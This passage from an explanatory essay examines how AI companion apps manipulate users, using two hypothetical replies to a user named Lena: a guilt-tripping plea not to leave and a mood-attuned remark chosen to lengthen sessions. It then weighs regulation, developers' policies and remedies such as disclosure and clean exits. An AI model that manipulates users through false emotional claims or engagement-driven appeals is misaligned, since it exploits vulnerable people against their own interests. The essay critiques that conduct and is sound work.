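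Sunstein recognises this problem and recommends that legislators start by banning particular practices. His *Manipulation* opens with cases that show why. In one, a hotel advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" without mentioning another $90 in resort, cleaning and beach fees. A legislature can require hotels to advertise the full price. In another, a government puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets to discourage smoking. A ban on influencing people through fear would cover these warnings, which many people think are justified.

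Legislators could treat Reply C much as they might treat the hotel. They could prohibit companions from claiming to suffer when a user leaves, without having to define manipulation. They would need to decide what to do about users who choose a possessive character because they enjoy the drama. They could allow such lines within a story but not when the user is trying to leave the app.

Reply D is harder to regulate this way, because no sensible law would prohibit telling people that they sound tired. A closer comparison is another of Sunstein's cases, in which a social media platform's AI tries to maximise engagement by learning which videos each user is most likely to click on, and some users seem to become addicted. Each video may be harmless, so a rule would have to address how the platform selects them. For AI companions, a similar rule could stop companies from using session length to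 choose replies to people whose mood the software has inferred. Warm remarks would remain legal, but regulators would need access to companies' tests to enforce it.

### What developers require of themselves

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' ties to other people, which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Reply C clearly conflicts with this section, and Reply D probably does when Lena has plans with a friend. But a written rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

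The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 comes closer to the philosophical accounts of manipulation. It permits appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. It also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Reply C fails the first test if the companion isn't lonely. Reply D would probably fail the second, since the full explanation would be "I said that because it keeps people like you here". The constitution allows people to rely on Claude if they would endorse this on reflection, and says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. This is close to asking Claude to serve users' considered interests.

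Google DeepMind has focused on more dangerous forms of manipulation. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model's capabilities call for extra precautions. The company is concerned that someone could misuse a model to change beliefs and behaviour on a scale that causes severe harm. Neither of Lena's replies comes close to that. Akbulut and colleagues, who describe the company's manipulation tests for Gemini 3, use a much broader definition. They argue that manipulation always involves process harm, even if it fails to change anyone's mind, and that developers should test for this before release. A company could therefore use their method to look for guilt trips, even though the framework doesn't focus on them.

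All three companies mainly offer general assistants. Their policies matter for the many people who use those assistants as companions but don't bind the makers of companion apps such as PolyBuzz and Talkie.

### Which remedies might work

Telling people that a companion is a machine helps against manipulation that relies on their thinking it is human. It can protect a child, or someone contacted by a bot posing as a person. Most companion users already know they are talking to a machine, and the experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that knowing this may not make them much harder to influence. A more specific notice might help more. If Lena saw "This companion doesn't get lonely" directly after Reply C, the notice would contradict the claim that was making her feel guilty. Researchers could easily compare the effect of such a notice with that of a general reminder that the companion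 is a machine.

Showing users when and how a companion adapted its reply would address hidden influence. For Reply D, a useful explanation would mention the signal in Lena's voice and say that the company favoured replies that lengthened sessions in its tests. Lena could then discount the remark as she would a salesperson's praise. The evidence for this remedy is weak, since disclosure didn't clearly protect people's opinions in Wei and colleagues' experiment. However, those participants learned only that the chatbot was adapting to them, not how each reply had changed or whose interests the change served.

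An option to turn off emotion sensing would make it harder for a company to pick the moment when someone is vulnerable, while letting people who value attunement keep it. The choice would be real only if turning sensing off left the rest of the service unchanged. Companies could also leave sensing off until users asked for it. But the option would do little about Reply C, which needs no information about Lena's mood. It might not stop Reply D either, because the model's tendency to ask people to stay would remain. The companion could also still infer a lot from what Lena says, and Wei and colleagues' experiment is only tentative evidence that removing body signals would make a chatbot less persuasive.

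Changing the measure the system is tuned to increase would address the indifference to reasons that produced Reply D. The company could stop rewarding long sessions and ask users the next day whether they were glad they had stayed. It could also check whether the companion encourages people to keep their plans when they have said going out helps them. Flourish showed no manipulative farewells, so companies can avoid them, but this doesn't show that a different measure of success was the reason.

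This remedy can also fail. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, changes to training sometimes only made the manipulation subtler. People's answers the next day may also reflect the companion's influence. A company would need to keep testing how the new version treats different groups of users, especially those who are easily influenced. It would also need to share the results with regulators or independent researchers, because outsiders can't easily check a promise to stop maximising engagement.

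Clean exits would address the pressure to stay. When Lena said she was leaving, the companion would say goodbye and stop, without pleading, asking new questions or hinting at a secret. This remedy has the most direct evidence. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people left much sooner after an ordinary goodbye than after a manipulative one. The researchers haven't shown that clean exits make people less dependent or less lonely over several months.

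A rule on exits would need an exception for emergencies, since some goodbyes are signs that a person may be suicidal. It would also have to cover more than the last message. If Lena mentioned at five that she was seeing Ana at seven, a companion could spend two hours making her feel guilty and then say a polite goodbye.
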